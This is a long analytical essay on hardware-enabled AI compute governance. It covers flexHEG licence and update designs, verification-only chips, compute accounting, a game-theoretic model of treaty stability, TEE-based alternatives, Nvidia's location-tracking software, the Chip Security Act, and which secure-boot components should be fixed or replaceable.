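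Licences can also give the issuer more power than the updates require. Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules, which generally apply to everyone, from discretionary mechanisms, which an authority can use against a particular device. A licence that is identical for all chips and only raises the minimum version is close to a rule. If each licence is valid for one serial number, the issuer can shut down a single customer by not renewing its licences. Both kinds of licence keep firmware up to date, so the need for updates does not by itself justify licences for individual chips.

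### The clock

An expiry date is useless if the owner can set the clock back. A secure real-time clock could prevent this, but it must keep running when the accelerator has no external power. Petrie and Aarne mention an alternative, a cycle counter that measures how long the chip has operated. The chip stops after a certain number of cycles unless it receives a new licence.

A cycle counter does not advance while the chip is off, so an operator could secretly leave chips unused and save their operating time. Chips with a fresh three-month allowance under the old limit could stay off for a year and then still run for three months under that limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators could be required to report their usage, but a mechanism that was supposed to work without reports would then depend on them.

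A device that only measures the time since its last licence may also accept the same licence twice. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* prevents this with a nonce, a number that a circuit generates for one use. The circuit sends the nonce to the authority, probably through the chip's owner, and the authority returns a licence that is valid only for that nonce. Each request has a new nonce, so an old licence doesn't match it.

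But this requires the chip to send out a small message. Dalrymple wanted chips that could work behind a data diode, and Petrie and Aarne also recommend data diodes as a convenient way to deliver frequent licences. A chip that can only receive cannot request a licence for its own nonce. It has to use the date to check whether a licence is current, so it needs a clock that the owner cannot manipulate.

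### How little stays fixed

According to the caption to Algorithm 1, updates can change the list of signers, as Dalrymple wanted, and also the authorisation logic. Version 14 might raise the threshold from three signers to four, or use a different procedure. The algorithm that the manufacturer installs is therefore only the starting rule, and three signers could replace it with a single update.

The fixed core still includes the circuits, the boot code and the tamper response, but it does not permanently determine who may issue new rules, as the core of a plain hybrid design might. Petrie's own circuit design for a chip licence is much more rigid. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it puts the public keys into read-only memory at manufacture, so the signers cannot transfer their authority to anyone who would use a different key.

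Because the signers can replace the update check, a mistake in a new version could block all later updates. For example, if version 14 mistakenly required six signatures when there were only five signers, no later update could pass. If the firmware also had an expiry date, and extensions went through the same faulty check, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. The signers would need to test every change to the update check on spare devices before releasing it.

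Stolen keys are a greater danger, and Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys as a possible attack. A state that obtained three of the five keys could sign a version that accepts only its own key and install it on all its chips. The other signers could then no longer update those chips. A permanent list of signers would not help, because the thief could still approve any rules it liked and nobody could ever cancel a stolen key. A replaceable list is safer as long as somebody notices the thefts in time, because the signers can remove the first stolen key before the thief gets a second and a third.

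### Why the 2025 reports prefer replaceable checks

Petrie and Aarne argue for replaceable checks mainly because flaws in a permanent part would remain. They discuss a fallback version of the firmware that slows the accelerator but that nobody can revoke. If it had a security vulnerability, the signers could fix it only with the cooperation of the owners, who might want to exploit it. Any other permanent restriction on future rules has the same problem. Aarne and Petrie add that firmware will need repairs even if the policy never changes, because bugs and new AI techniques can undermine a rule that everybody still supports.

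Petrie and colleagues doubt permanent limits on future rules for reasons besides the missing formal definitions. Such a limit would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, so engineers would have to get it perfectly right the first time. The language for writing the rules would have to be general enough to express whatever later agreements require, yet simple enough for people to recognise a backdoor or kill switch in the rules. Even if engineers solved these problems, the people with the power to make rules might decline to limit themselves.

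These are good arguments against permanent limits on the content of rules, but weaker ones for a replaceable signature check. Algorithm 1 is a few dozen lines long and does not have to analyze the firmware it approves. Engineers could make it permanent and still let updates change the rules, the signers and the threshold. The best reason to keep it replaceable is probably that, if somebody breaks the signature scheme, a permanent check would accept forgeries for as long as the chips remain in use. Quantum-resistant signatures would reduce this risk, though nobody can rule out other kinds of attack.

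The added flexibility weakens the guarantees to owners. In the revised design, if enough signers agree, they can break Dalrymple's promise that no update could make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues recognize this problem and conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is probably to use the devices for verification, perhaps along with voluntary commitments from owners, and to leave out forced updates.

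## Chips that report what they did and enforce nothing

A flexHEG set up only for verification signs statements about the accelerator's work but cannot restrict what its owner does. Petrie and colleagues consider this version the closest to Dalrymple's vision in practice. The owner decides who sees the statements, though a government can still demand them by law.

Petrie and colleagues gave up on a self-governing chip for other reasons besides the difficulty of limiting future rules. Malicious intent is not visible in a computation. For example, a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the owner wants to repair them or exploit them. The chip's rules, updates and tamper protection would also have to be practically flawless, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. States might also regard binding international rules as a violation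 of their sovereignty.

The fixed core has less to do in a device that only reports. It must check the firmware at start-up, protect the key that signs the statements, and erase that key if somebody breaks into the device. It doesn't need an expiring licence or a way to stop the accelerator. The set of components that must be trusted shrinks much less, because a program that miscounts operations produces a false statement with a valid signature.

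### From receipts to a single claim

Besides the number of operations, a receipt can contain a hash of the data, so a developer can later prove to an auditor which data it used. Guarantee processors can also combine receipts. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations to a model. A guarantee processor checks the signatures on their receipts, adds the numbers to get 9 × 10^25, and signs a new receipt that contains only the claim "less than 10^26 operations". The developer hands over only this new receipt.

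Each statement also includes the version of the rules in force, so a regulator who has lowered the limit can reject statements made under the old rules.

Guarantee processors can only sign claims that a program can check, and "safe" is too vague for that. For vague claims, the developer might have to show the detailed receipts to a representative of the verifier, who would read them in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could later do this job, with stronger guarantees that it passes on only its conclusion.

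A developer may also need to prove that it has not trained a model above the limit. A single receipt cannot show this, because the developer could leave the forbidden run out of its reports. Under a proposed solution called compute accounting, the developer submits receipts for everything its chips did, and the verifier checks that they add up to the chips' total capacity. The 10,000 chips from the earlier example can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the developer proves that it used 1.5 × 10^25 to run existing models and 0.5 × 10^25 for small training runs, and that the chips were otherwise idle, they had no capacity left for any other work. If the receipts added up to only 2 × 10^25, with no proof of idleness, the developer would have to explain the missing 0.6 × 10^25.

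### Binding commitments

A report covers only the past, so an owner who proves full compliance on Monday can start a forbidden run on Tuesday. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose binding commitments as a middle path. An owner puts their own chips under a rule for a fixed time, cannot lift it early, and can prove this to others. The chips then enforce a rule, but one the owner chose. This requires some equipment that a pure reporting device does not need, such as a way to stop the accelerator and a clock the owner cannot set forward.

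Suppose states X and Y have 10,000 chips each and want to promise each other not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither wants to commit first, because the other could then refuse. A commitment that takes effect only if the other side makes the same one is difficult to implement on the chips, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the states take turns, each committing some of its chips at a time.

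1. In January, X commits 2,500 chips until 30 June. Y checks the signed statements and commits 2,500 of its own until the same date.
2. They repeat this until all 20,000 chips are under the limit. If Y stops halfway, X has at most 2,500 more chips under the limit than Y.
3. Both have promised to renew by 30 April, for the period from July to December. They renew in turns as well.
4. If Y has not renewed by 30 April, X knows two months before any of Y's chips become free. X's remaining chips become free on the same day.

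The common end date matters. If every commitment simply lasted six months, the chips of the state that went first would become free first.

During a commitment, an update could fix a bug in the counting program, but it could also remove the limit. X would probably insist on approving any update to Y's chips before 30 June, which would bring back a small version of the quorum. The commitment covers only the chips that X knows about.

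### The case for leaving enforcement out

In a verification-only agreement, the signers cannot shut down anyone's chips, and a dispute among them cannot lock down every device. Petrie and colleagues say that verification-only devices would give states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie add that owners always know what they are verifying and can refuse a demand, for example because it is illegal.

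This is mostly convincing, though they admit that a ready-made system for verifying claims would make some reporting requirements easier to impose. A government that can easily get trustworthy reports will probably ask for more of them. An owner would also want to know whether "verification only" is a property of the hardware or just a setting. The general flexHEG design can both verify and enforce, so a state could legally require its companies to install enforcing firmware, though owners would at least see this happening.

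Another advantage of chips that only report is that a flaw gives less of an advantage to the state that finds it. Suppose all chips enforce a common rule set, and one state discovers a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions on its own chips. It could then block every further update by withholding its signature, and be the only state without restrictions. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to many major states. If the chips only report, the other states can respond as soon as they notice a violation, because their chips aren't restricted either.

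An enclosure that reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it is also enough for reporting chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that all governance hardware should aim for this standard, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than for complete resistance to tampering.

### Violations that reports cannot stop

Reporting works only if someone can punish those who break the rules or stop reporting. Terrorists may not care about sanctions, and they could smuggle the chips out of the country and never report again. A smuggled chip with enforced rules would still block the forbidden computation. Some harm is also irreversible. An enforced rule could prevent a developer from moving a model's weights to unapproved devices, whereas a log would only show the transfer afterwards.

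States can exploit the same weakness. In what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", a government lets some of its chips "go missing" and takes them to a secret data centre. The loss is plausible only if some chips do get lost, but in a large country even a low rate is enough. If a state owns a million chips and 1 per cent disappear every year, it could hide 10,000, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 116 days. Possible remedies include a register with random inspections, the destruction of broken chips at a trusted facility, and licences that the issuer can verifiably refuse to renew for missing chips, though such licences would give up the verification-only approach.

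Incomplete coverage weakens both reporting and enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, states that if an agreement sets a threshold above which violations become possible, parties must verify *all* computing power above it. Aarne and Petrie expect enforcement to add little to reporting when only some data centres have flexHEGs, because anyone willing to break the rules openly could move to ordinary chips.

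### A model of when states would keep the agreement

Whether detection is enough depends on how much a cheater can gain before the others react. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two states with an agreement. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 1, the value of the current balance of power. If one defects, the other gives up the agreement once it notices, and they race. With probability *p*, the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise one state achieves a dominant position worth *W*, and the loser gets 0. The first defector wins with probability *q*, which is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once and higher if the defector builds up a lead. Neither state gains by defecting as long as

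*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *W* is at most 1.5 and *p* is at least 0.1, so defection is worthwhile only if the defector has a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. They find it plausible that flexHEGs could detect violations quickly enough to make such high odds very unlikely. They base the value of *p* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They assume that the risk is higher in a race without coordination and that it includes lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war.

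The same inequality gives these thresholds for other values:

| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | The agreement holds if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

The value of winning matters most. If states value dominance at three times the current balance, even immediate detection does not hold the agreement together at a 10 per cent risk. Aarne and Petrie say that *W* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued additional territory and resources linearly, so 1.5 is a substantial assumption. (Their main text gives it as "≥1.5", but the argument requires the "≤1.5" of the appendix.)

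They also claim that cooperation is stable for any *q* if *p* is greater than 1/*W*, but their inequality requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/*W*. The mistake is harmless for *W* below 2, but for *W* = 5 the risk must exceed 80 per cent, not 20.

In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which makes racing look less attractive than it is. If a state values defeat at 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the direction of this bias but do not calculate its size.

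They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules. With reporting, *q* stays near 0.5 because the other side can respond immediately. With enforced rules, a state that has secretly learned to disable them gets a head start while its rival is still looking for a way to free its own chips. The exception would be a violation that could bring victory within hours, which they do not currently find plausible. But an agreement based on reporting can collapse very suddenly, because all the chips are immediately available for the race. In the model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, since a higher *p* discourages defection, so an agreement that is stable in this sense may still be dangerous.

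The model assumes a value for *q* and shows how low that value has to be, but it does not show that chips can detect violations quickly. It leaves out terrorists and companies, and it treats every violation as a complete break. It also shows only that two states have no reason to stop cooperating if they trust each other to cooperate; if each expects the other to race, both will race.

### Funding new hardware or using what exists

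The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a plan by Nora Ammann and Dalrymple to develop the hardware. They propose a three-year public programme of about $30 million, run either like a DARPA project with competing teams or by a focused research organisation, usually a non-profit that tackles one technical problem. The programme would build a prototype that works in a realistic environment, then leave production to industry. They argue that companies would not build it in time on their own because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

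They compare today's AI market with the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled. Developers could sell models for critical uses more easily if buyers could verify claims about them. The main risk is tampering, just as dishonest sellers wind odometers back. The plan therefore includes a tamper-responsive enclosure and an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass, so that the guarantee processor does not have to rely on the rest of the hardware.

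Other researchers start with confidential computing, which is already on sale. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as a set of technologies that protect data in storage, in transit and in use, often through a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated part of a computer system that encrypts its data before storing them in memory and can attest to the program it has loaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* claims that such systems already provide, or almost provide, several of the functions people expect from flexHEGs.

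*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes building verification on private AI services from companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp. In these services, the user's software checks the remote TEE's attestation before sending any data, and an auditor would do almost the same. The companies already have a commercial reason to solve some of the problems of verification, such as letting outsiders audit their software without revealing proprietary techniques.

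An attestation shows which program the TEE loaded, so the program itself has to produce the receipts. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system that does this for billing. Language-model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and customers usually cannot check the count. In one version of the system, a program inside a TEE checks the usage figures, and an auditor can later verify the signed receipt. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines a more ambitious certificate that would link every output to its input, the model's weights and the configuration of the TEE. The paper finds no vendor that sells such a certificate and rates it as still requiring research and development.

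Counting training operations on existing chips is harder. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. An owner who controlled the firmware might therefore be able to falsify the count.

All TEE systems depend on the chip's manufacturer, whose certificates make the attestations credible, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes the same caveat for a much less contentious use, assessing grant applications. A funding agency may be content to trust Intel or AMD, but a rival state probably won't be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, so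 that the two sides need not trust the same processor. Somebody still has to check the recordings for violations, and the recordings don't cover clusters that their owners never declared.

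## The case against building a new core

No manufacturer sells an accelerator with a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure, and some people think none should. One objection is that signed firmware on existing chips can do enough for now. Another is that any control built into a chip makes it less secure. The second objection also applies to signed firmware, because a firmware licence that can stop a chip is the kind of control that critics consider a security weakness.

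### A licence that existing chips could check

The most detailed firmware design comes from Petrie, one of the main flexHEG researchers. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie took the idea of offline licensing from the CNAS and RAND reports and looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update.

The licence is a small file with three entries: the ID of one chip, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a chip's circuits, so the allowance is roughly an amount of running time.) A regulator signs the file. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

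1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the signature, using the regulator's public key. It also checks that the chip ID is its own, that the allowance makes sense, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
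4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

This control is crude because a cycle counts the same whether the chip is training a frontier model or doing something harmless, so the licence can't set a limit of 10^26 operations. Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. He thinks the firmware would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it doesn't have to recognise workloads. He roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

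The design relies on secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory, which holds the chip's ID and the record of used licences. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though Petrie couldn't tell how much secure memory is free. If the chip keeps its record in fuses, there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per 7.7-day licence, 100 bits would last just over two years. Restarts use up the bits faster, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. Larger allowances would make the bits last longer, but would also let a chip run for longer after the regulator decides to stop it. A chip without suitable memory could request a new authorisation from the regulator at every start.

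Petrie thinks the regulator should decide who gets licences, because manufacturers have a conflict of interest. But the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the regulator still has to trust the manufacturer.

### What the firmware leaves exposed

Petrie acknowledges that somebody with physical access could tamper with the wires that feed the meter, find a way to use the chip that avoids the check, or disable the part that halts the chip. Secure boot also remains vulnerable to the voltage glitches mentioned earlier. He suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, but the defence of the halting mechanism depends on details he didn't have. His main argument is that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

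Other attacks are easy to repeat. Suppose version 13 introduces licensing, version 14 has a bug that lets owners skip it, and version 15 fixes the bug. A chip still on version 13 can install version 14 at any time, because it has a higher number and a valid signature. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them.

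Chips that customers already own are a bigger problem, because someone has to install the first update. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. This might persuade a large cloud company but is very unlikely to persuade a smuggler, so the scheme does little about chips that have already been smuggled.

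For export controls, however, the case for firmware is strong. The US government does not need China to trust the mechanism, and it already has legal power over Nvidia. Firmware could even support more complicated rules. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which existing chips produce evidence about their work and auditors check it before the chips get new licences. A developer that exceeded 10^26 operations, or refused to report, would get no more licences. This would allow enforcement without new hardware, though everyone involved would have to trust the manufacturer's firmware and the chip's limited physical protection.

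### Years of waiting for new silicon

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware has two parts. The first is the 1 to 4 years they allow for manufacturers to add the new components to all leading accelerator designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second is the further 2.7 to 3.9 years that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development, according to the research institute Epoch AI's analysis of how quickly each generation of Nvidia chips displaces the last.

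The count begins when a manufacturer starts serious work. If that happened in January 2027, the old chips would lose their importance between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. The second part of the estimate also assumes that total computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, so that new chips soon outnumber old ones. Petrie and Aarne note that growth might slow after 2030, when data centres could need a significant fraction of all electricity, which would make the wait longer.

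By these figures, integrated hardware could not have met the paper's target of large-scale deployment by 2027, even if a manufacturer had started on the day of publication. The paper therefore also considers retrofitting, for example by replacing an accelerator's network controller with one that acts as the guarantee processor, or by plugging a device into a spare slot in the server. Retrofitting takes less time and depends less on the manufacturer, but an attacker can more easily separate the added part from the accelerator.

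### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has meanwhile built a modest control in ordinary software. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated an optional program that estimates a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The program uses the confidential-computing functions of recent GPUs and measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so making a distant chip look close would require another device near the server that could answer with the chip's secret key.

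The product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on the customer's servers collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the next two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips provide cryptographic attestation through it, so Nvidia presumably has to rely more on the customer's honesty for an H100.

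The software can't disable a GPU or change how it behaves. It was also entirely voluntary at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. Nvidia has since added commercial pressure. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery.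 Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no mention of penalties.

A contract can make the tool useful even though the chip does not enforce anything. If a provider bought 2,000 GPUs and only 1,500 appear in the system, an inspector knows to ask about the other 500. But the tool covers only customers who have a relationship with Nvidia that they could lose.

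### Why a control might be a weakness

In August 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals for hardware controls that could remotely disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes the objection that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

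A regulator who can stop a million chips needs a key, and a thief who steals the key can stop them too. Because all the chips share one mechanism, a single flaw affects all of them, including those in hospitals and air-traffic systems, which Reber lists among the users of Nvidia's GPUs. If the flaw is in the fixed core, no update can repair it. Nvidia prefers software features that the user controls, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, because a user can refuse or remove them.

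Buyers may also suspect a control that does not exist. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. The regulator cited "serious security issues" and claimed that American AI experts had revealed functions for tracking the chips and shutting them down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

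The regulator had reasons to be suspicious. That spring, US congressman Bill Foster had announced a plan for rules that would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. A proposal was apparently enough to make a foreign government question chips that Nvidia said had no such function. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, also argues that what it calls "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage confidence in American chips, and it opposes them for that reason, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

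### The Chip Security Act

The SIA's target was the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster, Bill Huizenga and others introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track their exported advanced AI chips, or keep a checked inventory of them, to stop buyers from passing them on to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

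The bill does not require a particular technology. Companies could use inspections, sworn statements, or a signal that the processor sends when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The signal would be the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, found in September 2026 that it would also be the cheapest. The bill would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip, so companies could comply without a new core or a kill switch.

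In March 2026 the SIA nevertheless called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had been more confident in private. Foster told the magazine that when he discussed the technical side with Nvidia's representatives, they said that of course they could do it. His account alone is weak evidence, because he sponsors the bill and said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia had been offering such software for six months by the time Foster spoke.

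The feasibility of the checks is mostly settled where customers cooperate. It is less clear whether they work against an owner who tries to defeat them, because the evidence from 100,000 GPUs involves only willing operators.

The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to approve its inclusion in the final bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the text had changed little and that both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for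 half a century.

A vote on something closer to Petrie's design may follow. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies much more directly to that plan than to the Chip Security Act.

### The flexHEG researchers' replies

Petrie and colleagues expected some readers to find flexHEGs excessive and others to find them too slow to be useful, and they admit that one of these groups may be right. They reply to the first group that the devices are meant for risks from future AI systems, and that development has to start years before anyone needs them. They also think the research would be useful even if no treaty ever required a flexHEG. For example, two states could use a few prototypes to test each other's models, and better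 chip security would make it harder to steal a model's weights.

Proponents of flexHEGs see existing technology as a first step towards them, not an alternative. The first systems would combine today's confidential computing with a special network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would provide the physical protection. Governments could then require such systems in some data centres, and flaws found in use would inform the next design. States would jointly inspect the designs and factories only later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. Petrie's firmware licences fit this path well because they would also work on later chips with better protection.

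The main disagreement is whether to fund the later stages now. The best argument for doing so is the deployment estimate, because governments that wait until somebody breaks the firmware on thousands of chips could need another four to eight years to replace it. That delay matters only if they will need protection against such an attacker. Petrie and colleagues concede that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough.

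The flexHEG researchers agree with much of what Nvidia says about hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie expect security features in commercial chips to fall short of what a treaty needs, because manufacturers hurry to release new products and buyers can't judge how secure the chips are. They also take backdoors seriously, citing the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They conclude that controls need open designs that rival states can examine, whereas Nvidia concludes that there should be no such controls. Open designs answer Reber's complaint about mechanisms that work without the user's knowledge, but they don't remove the danger of a stolen key. The owner of an H100 can currently refuse a firmware update that would stop the chip, an option the owner would lose if the chip needed an expiring licence.

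For states that can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules or sign false reports on its own. However, either could still create a kill switch by hiding a trigger that makes its own processor give a wrong answer.

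They would also test the factories' output. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance above 99.99 per cent for the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. But an attacker who wants to steal a model's weights may need only one compromised device, and inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of picking it.

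## Which parts must never change

If several governments build a new core, they have to choose between two risks for each part. A fixed part keeps its flaws for as long as the chip is in use, while the parties who sign updates can change a replaceable part to work against the chip's owner or each other.

### The boot code and the signature check

The boot code runs before anything else, so no other program on the chip can check it. An owner who could rewrite it could delete the signature check and start any firmware. Dishonest signers would gain less, because they already control the later firmware, but they could make their control permanent with boot code that accepts only their own signature. But if the boot code can never change, nobody can repair a bug in it or add a new signature algorithm.

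Designers therefore keep the fixed code short and put the rest in a second stage. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, is one of two designs Petrie and colleagues suggest as a basis for the guarantee processor. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a first stage in read-only memory that does minimal set-up, verifies the signature on the next stage and starts it. Even this simple stage has modules for boot policy, memory protection and shutdown, according to the *Mask ROM Specification*.

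The next stage, ROM_EXT, is in rewritable flash memory. OpenTitan's designers added it so that manufacturers can deliver security updates and their own settings, which the read-only code doesn't allow. The manufacturer, which OpenTitan calls the Silicon Creator, signs ROM_EXT. According to OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT*, this stage verifies the chip owner's first program and locks access to critical parts of the device. Once the owner's program starts, it can't overwrite the manufacturer's code. If any check fails, the device does not start.

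Caliptra, the other design that Petrie and colleagues suggest, has a similar division. Its read-only code verifies the firmware and starts a small stage called the First Mutable Code, which starts the main firmware.

*Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a way to patch the read-only code in the field on versions of OpenTitan built into larger chips. The designers intend this for rare, critical bugs and advise against relying on it. On a chip that enforces a treaty, anyone who could sign such a patch could undo everything the read-only code guarantees, and would outrank all the other signers.

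Petrie and Aarne require secure boot for the guarantee processor, which normally implies fixed boot code, but they don't specify how permanent that code has to be. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could disable themselves by wiping their boot ROM when sensors detect an intruder. This would work only if the boot code were in erasable memory. They also mention wiping data that the chip needs to start, which would disable the chip too but let the boot code stay read-only.

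Algorithm 1 checks signatures only when an update arrives, so the boot code needs its own check at every start. In OpenTitan, the boot code verifies a signature. Alternatively, the update program could store the hash of each approved file in protected memory, and the boot code would only have to compare hashes. Petrie and Aarne's list of features for the guarantee processor includes protected memory that could hold these hashes, since it is meant to detect changes to less trusted storage.

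Boot code that compares hashes needs no keys and no signature algorithm that might become obsolete. But an attacker who found one bug in the running firmware might be able to write their own hash into the protected memory, and the boot code would then accept the attacker's program at every start. If the boot code verifies signatures instead, the same bug gives the attacker control only until the next restart. The attacker could exploit the bug again, but only until a new version fixes it.

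The flexHEG reports do not specify which of these methods to use. Their design allows updates to replace Algorithm 1, so three dishonest signers out of five could lower the threshold to one.

### The version counter, the clock, the private key and the stop circuit

The rule that the version counter can only rise must never change. If an update could lower the counter, the signers could let a favoured owner's chips go back to an old version, such as version 12. Because the counter can't fall, the signers have to undo a faulty update by publishing the old code again under a higher number.

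A counter that only rises can also be sabotaged. Somebody with three signing keys could approve a version numbered at the counter's maximum, and the device would then reject every later repair. A fixed limit on how far one update can raise the counter would prevent this. At one step per update, exhausting a 32-bit counter would take more than four billion updates, but a chip that had been switched off for a year would have to install the versions it missed in order. Petrie and Aarne require rollback protection but don't discuss these details, and Petrie and colleagues left recovery from a faulty update to further research in the interim report.

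If updates could set the clock freely, dishonest signers could move it forward so that all licences expired at once, or back so that an expired licence became valid again. If nobody could adjust it, its errors would build up. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by 20 parts per million, or about ten minutes a year. That is harmless for three-month licences, but Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would need corrections within the first year. A fixed rule could limit signed corrections to a few minutes a month. In the interim report, the battery and sensors that protect the enclosure also protect the clock, but Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an update may adjust the clock.

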